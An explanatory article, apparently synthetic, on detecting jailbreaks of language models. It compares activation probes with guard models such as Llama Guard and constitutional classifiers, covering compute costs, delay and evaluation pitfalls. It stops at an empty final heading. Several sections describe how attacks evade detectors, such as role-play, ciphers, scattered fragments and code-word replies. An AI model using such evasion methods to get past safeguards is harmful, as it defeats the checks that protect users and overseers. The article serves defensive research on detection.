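# Activation probes and guard models compared on new jailbreaks

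## Jailbreaks, guard models and activation probes

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation designed to get that help anyway. Training alone does not stop jailbreaks reliably, so developers of the most capable models also run a detector that can block a request or cut off a reply. The model that the detector guards is called the *protected model*.

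Most jailbreak detectors follow one of two designs. A *guard model* is a separate language model that classifies the protected model's input, output, or both. An *activation probe* is a much smaller classifier that uses the numbers the protected model computes internally as it processes that text. Either can learn to catch attacks that its developers have already collected, but attackers keep inventing new ones, and it is much less clear which design detects those better.

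### Jailbreaks and their families

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes a jailbreak attack as a search for the prompt that makes the model most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's harmful goal. With a detector in place, the attack succeeds only if the detector lets the exchange through and the model's response is still harmful. A prompt that gets past the detector still fails if the model refuses it. The survey therefore separates the share of attacks that pass the detector from the share that also end in a harmful answer, which can be far smaller.

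An *attack family* is a group of jailbreaks that share one technique. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack a small Italian-English model, and sorted the techniques in the resulting 1,364 conversations, together with those in earlier literature, into seven families:

- impersonation, where the attacker wraps the request in a role or a story;
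- privilege escalation, where the attacker pretends to have special authority over the model;
- persuasion, by emotional appeal, false expertise or urgency;
- cognitive overload, where the request sits among distracting tasks or arrives in fragments;
- obfuscation, by codes, misspellings and the like;
- goal conflict, where the attacker sets some other instruction against the model's safety rules;
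- data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts material that the model learns from.

Other researchers sort jailbreaks by how the attacker found the prompt. Some attackers write prompts by hand. Others run an algorithm that changes a string of characters step by step until the model complies, or use a second language model to revise the prompt based on the refusals. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) sorts attacks both ways, with one label for the search and another for the disguise, which it calls the "carrier".

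How jailbreaks are sorted into families determines which ones count as new. A *held-out family* is one used only to test a detector, not to train it or set its threshold. An automated search can rediscover role-play and produce new prompts that use a familiar disguise, so an experiment that holds out "everything found by automated search" may be much easier for a detector than one that holds out role-play. An *adaptive attack*, which can belong to any family, is one that the attacker develops against the particular detector it has to pass.

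### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is the standard example of a guard model. Its input is one block of text with four parts (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The first part is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's. The second is a policy, a numbered list of harm categories that describes what is safe and unsafe in each. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the format for the answer. Llama Guard then generates its answer as text, as any language model does. The first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories.

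A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability that its first word is "unsafe" can be used as a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a *threshold*, and the system flags any text that scores above it.

Inan and colleagues built the guard by fine-tuning (further training for one task) the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house testers. In some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to judge by the categories in the policy it was given rather than by a fixed idea of harm.

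A *prompted classifier* is not fine-tuned, so it needs no labelled examples for training. In Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave an ordinary Gemini model a fixed instruction followed by a user's text, and used its answer as the classification. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model between the two kinds, fine-tuned to reason about whatever policy a developer supplies. It contrasts this model with older moderation classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled cases. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Many specialised and prompted systems are available, and *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers.

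### Constitutional classifiers

Labelled attacks are scarce, and for the worst harms nobody wants to collect many. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generates them instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the list, then harmful and harmless replies to each. Another model removes any refusals. To produce more examples, the researchers translate and paraphrase the existing ones, apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and have a model invent further attacks from descriptions of those techniques. Finally, they add large pools of harmless text and fine-tune a language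 model on all the data.

A *constitutional classifier* is a guard model with a particular kind of training data. That data already contains many jailbreak techniques, so it may include a technique that is absent from Llama Guard's training data, and a fair test has to check for this. Sharma and colleagues point out that the same data can also train a probe, so guard models and probes need not differ in training data.

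### Prompt, reply or both

An *input classifier* judges the prompt and can stop an attack before the protected model writes anything. An *output classifier* judges the reply. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Hugging Face's copy of Meta's description of its 2025 guard, explains that waiting for the reply can avoid an unnecessary block, since the protected model may answer an unsafe prompt safely. As the reply is written, Anthropic's output classifier estimates at each word whether the full reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate crosses the threshold.

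Classifiers that judge the prompt and the reply separately can miss attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model answer in metaphors and code words that looked innocent without the prompt. Anthropic's remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with its prompt. Llama Guard 4 also needs the user's message as context when it judges a reply, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

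### What a probe computes

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Every layer updates each token's vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The resulting vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the model's *activations*.

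Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at the tenth token can reflect only the first ten tokens. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) explain in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, the last token of the user's instruction is therefore the earliest place where a vector can represent the whole request. A few fixed formatting tokens follow, and the model uses the vector at the last of these to pick the first token of its reply. A probe at the last instruction token may therefore pick up something different from a probe at the last formatting token, where the model's decision to answer or refuse must already be present.

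The simplest probe is linear. If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in one token's activation vector, the score is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if p exceeds the threshold. In a toy model with three numbers per token, activations (2, 1, 0.5), weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1 give a sum of 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7, so p is about 0.67. The probe would flag this token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

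To find the weights, researchers run labelled harmful and harmless texts through the protected model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the protected model. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and a linear probe works only to the extent that harmful and harmless texts are separated along such a direction. Kramár and colleagues take activations from a single layer near the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector. They found that probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. A probe can also be a small neural network, which can draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless texts.

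A probe adds very little computation because the protected model computes its activations anyway. But it requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only reach the model through a company's interface can't use one.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 scores, which have to be *pooled* to reach one decision. Suppose that a harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens scores 5 on each token (before the sigmoid, where scores above 0 lean towards harmful) and the other 980 tokens score −1. The mean is −0.88, so averaging hides the harmful passage. The maximum is 5, which catches it, but one stray token with a score of 5 in a harmless prompt gives the same maximum. An average over a sliding window of 16 tokens separates the two cases, because its highest value is 5 for the harmful passage and about −0.6 for the stray token.

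Cunningham and colleagues train with a 16-token window of this kind. When the probe is in use, they switch to an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into the previous average and so stores only one number. With attention pooling, the probe learns from the activations how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probes flagged too many long harmless prompts, and replaced the weighted average with a form of maximum.

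### Counting mistakes

A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Suppose four harmful prompts score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one of the four harmful prompts (a false-negative rate of 25%) and flags one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to 0% but raises the false-negative rate to 50%.

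*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Detectors with an AUROC of 0.85 can behave very differently at any one threshold. This matters because attacks are rare and a deployed detector must flag only a tiny share of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, compared several of their classifiers at thresholds where they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

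### Two opposing intuitions

The argument for activation probes is that they can detect disguised harmful requests that a guard model would miss from the text alone. If a model answers a request written in cipher, it has deciphered the request, so its activations presumably represent the plain version in some form.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) supported the idea experimentally. It examined requests where the model's response didn't match the request's harmfulness, such as harmful requests that the model accepted. Activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong.

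Only some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal intact. *HARC* (2026) found that one well-known role-play attack did, while an attack that hides its request in programming code suppressed both the harmfulness and refusal signals, leaving its activations close to those of harmless prompts. It is also unclear what a probe learns. Mishra and colleagues treat its score as a mixture of the model's judgment of the request and the model's plan to refuse. If the plan dominates, a disguise that makes the model less inclined to refuse also lowers the probe's score, and the probe fails on the jailbreaks it is meant to catch.

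That doubt motivates the use of a separate guard model, which is trained apart from the protected model and may not share its blind spots. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against the protected model and a detector misses 10% of attacks. If these failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through, but if the detector misses exactly the attacks that succeed against the model, 10% get through, the same as with no detector.

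Guards vary in how separate they are from the models they protect. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it is meant to protect, and Anthropic has guarded one Claude model with a classifier fine-tuned from another. Some detectors are even less separate, using retrained copies of the protected model's own layers. Guards also have a weakness that probes lack. A guard is often smaller than the model it protects, so it may fail to decode a cipher that the protected model can follow.

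Developers can run a probe and a guard model together. In a *cascade*, a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only some cases to one that uses more. An *ensemble* merges the scores of several detectors into one decision. The gain from an ensemble depends largely on how often the probe and the guard model miss the same attacks.

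## Compute and delay: what can be calculated

One can use a detector's size to estimate how much computation it adds, without running an experiment. The estimates for probes and guard models differ so much that large errors in the inputs, such as the one in the best-known worked example, hardly affect the comparison.

### Operations per token

This section counts each addition or multiplication of two numbers as one operation. A linear probe multiplies the d numbers in a token's activation vector by d weights and adds up the products, which takes about 2d operations. A probe on all L layers of the protected model therefore needs about 2Ld operations per token. The constant b and the sigmoid add a few more.

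A guard model passes every token through its own weight matrices. Each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 2N operations per token. This formula underestimates the guard's compute, especially on long prompts, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones.

Cunningham and colleagues apply both formulas to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, they assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The probe then needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. A guard the size of Gemma 3 4B needs 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

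Those dimensions are wrong for Gemma 3 27B. The model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog (Ji, 2025). The figure of 46 layers seems to come from the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, for which *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists 46 layers and a width of 4,608. A width of 4,096 fits neither model, but it equals the combined width of the attention heads in both, which may be where the number came from.

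With the correct dimensions, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations, and the guard needs about 12,000 times as many. The correction nearly doubles the probe's operation count but doesn't change the conclusion. A guard that used as few operations as this probe could have only L × d parameters, or about 333,000. Gemma 3 1B, a model meant for phones and similar devices, has about 3,000 times as many. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 60 layers and the same width for the newer Gemma 4 31B, so that model would give almost the same result.

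It is less obvious which N to use for some guards. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for any one token. A guard of this kind would need about as much compute per token as a 4-billion-parameter model, but its operator would still need memory for all 26 billion parameters.

Probes vary in size too. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached several to Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. The largest, which used attention to combine information across tokens and layers, had 35 million parameters. By the 2N rule, it takes about 70 million operations per token, roughly a hundred times as many as the linear probe on the much larger Gemma model, but about a hundredth as many as a 4-billion-parameter guard.

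| Computation | Formula | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B | 2d | 10,752 |
| Linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B | 2Ld | 666,624 |
| Attention probe with 35 million parameters | 2N | about 70 million |
| Guard the size of Gemma 3 4B | 2N | about 8 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 2N | about 54 billion |

Kramár and colleagues show that attention pooling takes little compute. Although each token's weight depends on all the others, the pooled score is a ratio of two sums over tokens, so a probe can keep running totals and update them as each token arrives. They estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a prompted Gemini classifier, which is roughly what the formulas predict.

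### The 23.7% overhead

Sharma and colleagues report, based on real traffic, that their constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These guard models were both fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. One read the prompt and the other read the reply.

The researchers estimated this figure from token prices and did not time a run. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, in which the average prompt had about 19,323 tokens and the average reply about 607. They multiplied these token counts by Anthropic's public prices for each model, then compared the cost of the classifiers with the cost of Sonnet. They assumed that the system would cache the classifiers' fixed instructions and that the output classifier would read each finished reply once.

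Prompts made up 97% of the tokens, so the 23.7% mostly reflects how much less Anthropic charges to read a token with Haiku than with Sonnet. Outsiders cannot check the figure against 2N, because prices include margins and hardware costs that are not part of operation counts, and Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models. The figure is at least plausible, since a 4-billion-parameter guard that reads everything a 27-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds 4/27, or about 15%, to the operations. The all-layer probe adds about 0.001%.

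The overhead also depends on how much text the guard model reads. Cunningham and colleagues' first exchange classifier, a Haiku-sized model that read both prompts and replies, used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Anthropic later reduced the compute by running a probe on every exchange and the guard model on only a few.

### When the verdict arrives

A language model processes the tokens of a prompt together in one pass, then writes its reply one token at a time, with a pass for each. This difference determines how much delay each kind of detector adds for the user.

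A guard on the prompt can run in parallel with the protected model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, point out that such a guard need not delay the first word of the reply, because it is much smaller than the protected model. A guard that writes out its reasoning first takes longer. When Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step about users' prompts, it wrote 233 tokens on average. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives 5 to 50 milliseconds as the typical time to generate a token, so that much reasoning would take about 1 to 12 seconds. Meanwhile, the operator must either hold back the reply or show it unchecked.

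A guard that checks the reply can read a token only after the protected model has written it, so it always lags by at least one pass of its own. For a small guard that receives every token immediately, the lag may be only a few milliseconds. But Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the reply in batches of tokens, so the user can see part of a harmful passage before the batch is complete, unless the system holds each batch back.

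Sharma and colleagues tested how often users would see harmful text before a streaming classifier stopped a reply. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier blocked a reply, they cut it at the token that crossed the threshold and had a language model judge what the user would already have seen. It rated 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. This figure assumes that the reply stops at once. In their earlier red-teaming exercise, where outsiders attacked the system for bounties, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one participant seemed for a while to have found a jailbreak that worked across the test questions.

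A probe needs no second pass because it reads activations that the protected model already computes to produce the next token. By the time that token exists, the probe has scored everything before it, so the system can withhold the token.

Smoothing reduces this advantage because it delays detection. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a moving average that starts at 0 and gives each new score half the weight. If a harmful passage scores 0.9 on every token, the average goes to 0.45, then 0.675, then about 0.79, so a detector with a threshold of 0.75 flags the passage on the third token. They also tested a *suffix probe*, which appends a question about harmfulness to the prompt and reads the activations at the end of that question. The protected model has to process the extra tokens, which can delay the reply.

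### What operation counts leave out

Running time does not fall in proportion to the number of operations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* timed linear probes that read the last prompt token at every layer of six models. These probes predicted whether the model should use a tool, but probes for jailbreaks use the same arithmetic. They took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds. The slowest, on Llama 3.3 70B, needs about 1.3 million operations, which a data-centre GPU can do in well under a microsecond, so nearly all of the measured time must have been spent fetching activations and starting the calculation.

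A delay of half a millisecond once per prompt is trivial beside the 10 to 100 milliseconds that the model typically takes to read the prompt. The same delay on every token could slow a reply by several per cent, unless engineers build the probe into the model's own computation. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes at once inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, and kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Each probe was a small logical rule, rather than a linear probe, and used features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. The system computed only the features that the rules used.

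Spanioli and David also note that full sparse autoencoders can take up enough GPU memory to limit how many users a system can serve at once. Anything else stored on the GPU leaves less room for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the tokens already processed. A plain linear probe has little effect on this space. At two bytes per number, the weights of the all-layer Gemma 3 probe fill about 0.7 megabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter guard.

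The activations are much larger. Gemma 3 27B produces 333,312 numbers per token across its layers, or about 0.67 megabytes. A probe on the same chip avoids transferring them, but if the probe ran on a different machine, a server producing 10,000 tokens a second for all its users would have to send it 6.7 gigabytes every second.

Storing activations becomes a burden during training. For a single million-token prompt, the activations of Gemma 3 27B would fill about 670 gigabytes for all layers, or 11 gigabytes for one layer. Kramár and colleagues probe one layer, so they save activations to disk and reuse them for every new probe design. Cunningham and colleagues probe all layers and recommend recomputing activations during training instead of storing them. Even with one layer, the activations for long prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, and training on them cost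 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

At a smaller scale, the experiments in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) stored about 414 gigabytes of data and activations for under $10 a month, but computing the activations took a machine with two H100 GPUs. Training the probes then took up to two hours on one older GPU. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model as a rival classifier took about two hours on one H100, so the probe's huge advantage in operations per token does not carry over to training time. Saving activations while a model writes can be slower still. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a study of how activations change as models reason, saving them slowed generation substantially, and the whole collection took weeks to months and filled about 3 terabytes.

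A developer with several models has to repeat much of this work for each one, because a probe's weights are specific to the model it was trained on. The all-layer probe for Gemma 3 27B has 333,312 weights, while Gemma 4 31B supplies only 322,560 numbers per token, so the Gemma 3 probe could not run on it. Even when two models' dimensions match, the same position in the vector can mean something different. Each new probe requires collecting activations, training and setting a threshold. A guard model reads text, so the developer can use the same guard for all the models, though its threshold may need adjusting.

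A probe needs access to the protected model's activations. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines may still need extra software to read them, since serving programs are designed mainly for speed. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), for example, presents a plug-in that reads internal states from models running on vLLM. Customers of a closed model can't read its activations, so they must rely on whatever detector the provider runs.

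Such a customer can still run a guard model on the input and output text. The customer can also run an open-weight model on the same text and train a probe on that model's activations, but this adds the 2N operations for the second model, and the probe no longer reads the protected model's own activations.

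## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A probe adds far less computation than a guard model, but only experiments can show which catches more new jailbreaks. Seemingly minor choices in an experiment's design can determine which does better.

### Three labels for one exchange

To count a detector's mistakes, researchers must first decide which exchanges it should have flagged. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, separate three labels that other studies often mix:

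- the request is harmful;
- the prompt contains a jailbreak disguise, such as a role-play story or a cipher;
- the model gave harmful help.

The labels for disguise and harmful intent depend only on the prompt. The label for harmful help also depends on the model, how it samples its reply, and the judge who rates it. A bread recipe requested in cipher is disguised but has no harmful intent. A plain request for bomb instructions has harmful intent whether or not the model answers it.

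A detector can do well on one label and badly on another. Wang, Ji and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the prompts from nine jailbreak attacks against Llama 3 8B, and it blocked about 30% of them. But the attacks produced harmful answers 22.7% of the time with the guard and 23.7% without it. Some of the attacks adjusted their prompts to each guard, so the two rates don't come from identical prompts, but most of the prompts Llama Guard blocked would apparently have failed anyway.

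*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) calculates the detection rate only over exchanges in which a judge found the model's output harmful, so a detector gets no credit for flagging failed jailbreaks.

### Why AUROC can mislead

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 90 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so roughly one flag in 12 is correct. If it needs a false-positive rate of 1% to catch the same 90, it flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, and roughly one flag in 112 is correct.

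AUROC barely reflects this difference. It equals the share of attacks caught, averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Nine tenths of that range lies above 10%, where the service would flag more than 100,000 harmless exchanges.

The detector with the higher AUROC can even be the worse one at a low false-positive rate. If detector A scores 90 of the 100 attacks above every harmless exchange and the other ten below all of them, its AUROC is 0.90. If detector B scores all 100 attacks just below the top 2% of harmless exchanges, its AUROC is 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 90 attacks and B catches none, because B has to flag about 20,000 harmless exchanges before it reaches the first attack.

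Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use *log-space AUROC*, which covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If T(f) is the share of attacks caught at false-positive rate f, and a perfect detector is to score 1, the formula is

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ T(f) / f df, with f running from 0.001 to 0.1.

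Detector A scores 0.90 on this measure and detector B about 0.35. Random guessing scores about 0.02 here but 0.5 on standard AUROC, so the two kinds of AUROC are not comparable.

A simpler measure would be the share of attacks caught at one low false-positive rate, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that too noisy. With 1,000 harmless test prompts, a single prompt can determine where the 0.1% threshold falls. Even a detector that flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts could have an actual false-positive rate of up to 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

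An operator still has to choose one threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the detection rate for each attack family at a strict false-positive limit, along with the resulting false-positive rate on traffic like the deployed system's. A detector with a high average detection rate can miss one family almost completely.

### The same false-positive rate on the same harmless traffic

Any detector can catch more attacks if its operator lowers the threshold, so comparing detection rates means little unless the false-positive rates match. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B with three text-only detectors: Prompt Guard 2 (a Meta classifier with 86 million parameters), Llama Guard 3, and Llama 3.1 8B itself as a prompted classifier. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-positive rate on the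 same harmless datasets.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
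| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

(An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email.)

On jailbreaks, the probe clearly beats Llama Guard at a matched rate of 3.0% but loses badly to Prompt Guard at 0.4%. Without matching rates, a reader could compare the probe's 55.6% with Prompt Guard's 48.5% and wrongly conclude that the probe is better. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe beats Prompt Guard on indirect injections at matched rates, but the matched figures are 37.3% for Prompt Guard and 20.5% for the probe.

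Researchers also need to set thresholds on data other than the test data. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Picking the threshold after seeing the test attacks gives the detector an advantage it wouldn't have against a new jailbreak. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) is fairer because it tunes the threshold for each held-out attack family on the other families and harmless prompts.

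The choice of harmless prompts can change the ranking too. Wang, Ji and colleagues measured false positives on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look toxic. Gradient Cuff, which examines the protected model's gradients, had the highest rate on AlpacaEval, 8.3%. A version of SelfDefend, a prompted classifier, had the highest rate on OR-Bench, 22.1%.

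Probes can also wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts. A test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed these false positives.

The false positive rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous doesn't predict how many users a deployed detector would block, since few real prompts are like that. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench in their harmless test set and expected it to produce far more false positives than typical traffic. It's best to report results for ordinary and dangerous-looking prompts separately, because a combined rate depends mostly on the proportion of each.

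### The same training examples

If a probe and a guard model are trained on different data, a difference in their results could come from their designs or from the data. Fomin's comparison has this problem because the probe was trained on a collection rich in jailbreaks and prompt injections, though never on the dataset under test, while the guards were used as Meta released them. Fomin points out that Llama Guard is strongest on the plain harmful requests it was built to catch. Its 28.9% on jailbreaks may therefore reflect its training data more than any limit of guard models. The comparison may also favor the guards in one respect, because nobody removed the test datasets from their training data.

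Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided both problems by training probes and separate guard models on the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts. Half were requests for information on building biological weapons, and half were harmless.

Training both on the same small dataset could favour the probe, because a guard model with billions of adjustable weights may gain more from extra examples than a linear probe does. A customer choosing between finished products may not care whether the training data is the same, since it is part of what they get. But an experiment on finished products can't show that reading activations works better than reading text.

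### New attacks, not just new prompts

Researchers usually test a probe by pooling prompts from several datasets, training on most of the prompts and testing on the rest. The test prompts are new to the probe, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

Fomin measured how much the usual train-test split inflates a probe's score. The experiment used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin first split the pooled prompts that way, then held out one whole dataset at a time (*leave-one-dataset-out* testing).

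| Protected model | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The usual split overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. All four probes look almost perfect under it, which hides the large differences between them. Results for individual datasets varied even more. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one set of prompt injections, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

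A likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could infer the label from any formatting quirk that identified the dataset. A second classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from the Llama activations 89.1% of the time.

Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 suspicious features from a related probe hardly changed its AUROC, and the gap persisted on datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts. Part of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling the scores of many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. A guard model fine-tuned on the same datasets could also learn the same shortcuts, and Fomin did not train one, so these results don't count against probes specifically.

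A held-out dataset can still contain attack families that appear in the training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) kept nine whole datasets out of training and removed duplicates within and between datasets. But its training sets included a collection called Jailbreak Prompts, and its test sets included another called Jailbreakchat. The two could easily share techniques even with no prompt in common.

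Fomin also tried holding out whole categories. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with the category held out, while accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. The jailbreak result may overstate how well the probe handles new jailbreaks, because that category contained only two datasets and Fomin filed several others with jailbreaks in them under "mixed". If those stayed in training, the probe had already seen similar techniques.

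One held-out family of attacks is not enough to rank detectors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 3% of attempts succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter guard model when a genetic algorithm wrote the attacks, and 19% when a language model wrote them. Testing with the genetic algorithm alone would have made the guard look far safer than it was. The language model also used far fewer tries, a median of 24 candidate prompts per harmful task compared with 720 for the genetic algorithm.

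### Disguises and vocabulary

If every enciphered prompt in a dataset is harmful, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging ciphers. It would also flag a harmless puzzle written in cipher, and it might learn nothing that helps with a new disguise. Researchers can rule this out by applying each disguise to both harmful and harmless requests, as Luo and colleagues do with their matched prompts. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* applies the same idea to attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. It adds those words to harmless requests too and measures how often the detector stops the reply.

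An operator may decide that some disguises are suspicious enough to block regardless of what they contain. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for instance, count teaching the model a new cipher as forbidden content. Under such a policy, a detector is right to flag the disguise, but this doesn't show that it can recognise a harmful request inside.

Vocabulary can be a shortcut as well. A simple check is to train a classifier only on how often each word or short phrase occurs in the prompt. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses such a classifier to set a lower bound on how much can be detected from wording alone. If a probe hardly beats this classifier, the test can't show that activations add anything.

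Classifiers based only on word counts do very well on many common tests. Wang, Wei and colleagues paired harmful and harmless datasets and split each pair in the usual way. Probes were over 98% accurate, but a word-count classifier scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection.

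Wang, Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether the probe was counting words, since a close score doesn't prove that it was. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts with harmless content but the same grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ordinary instructions and the harmful requests in AdvBench, recognised only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned the typical phrasing of AdvBench requests. The training data made this mistake easy because its harmless half contained few prompts phrased that way, and a guard model trained on the same data might have made it too.

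### GUARD-SLM against these criteria

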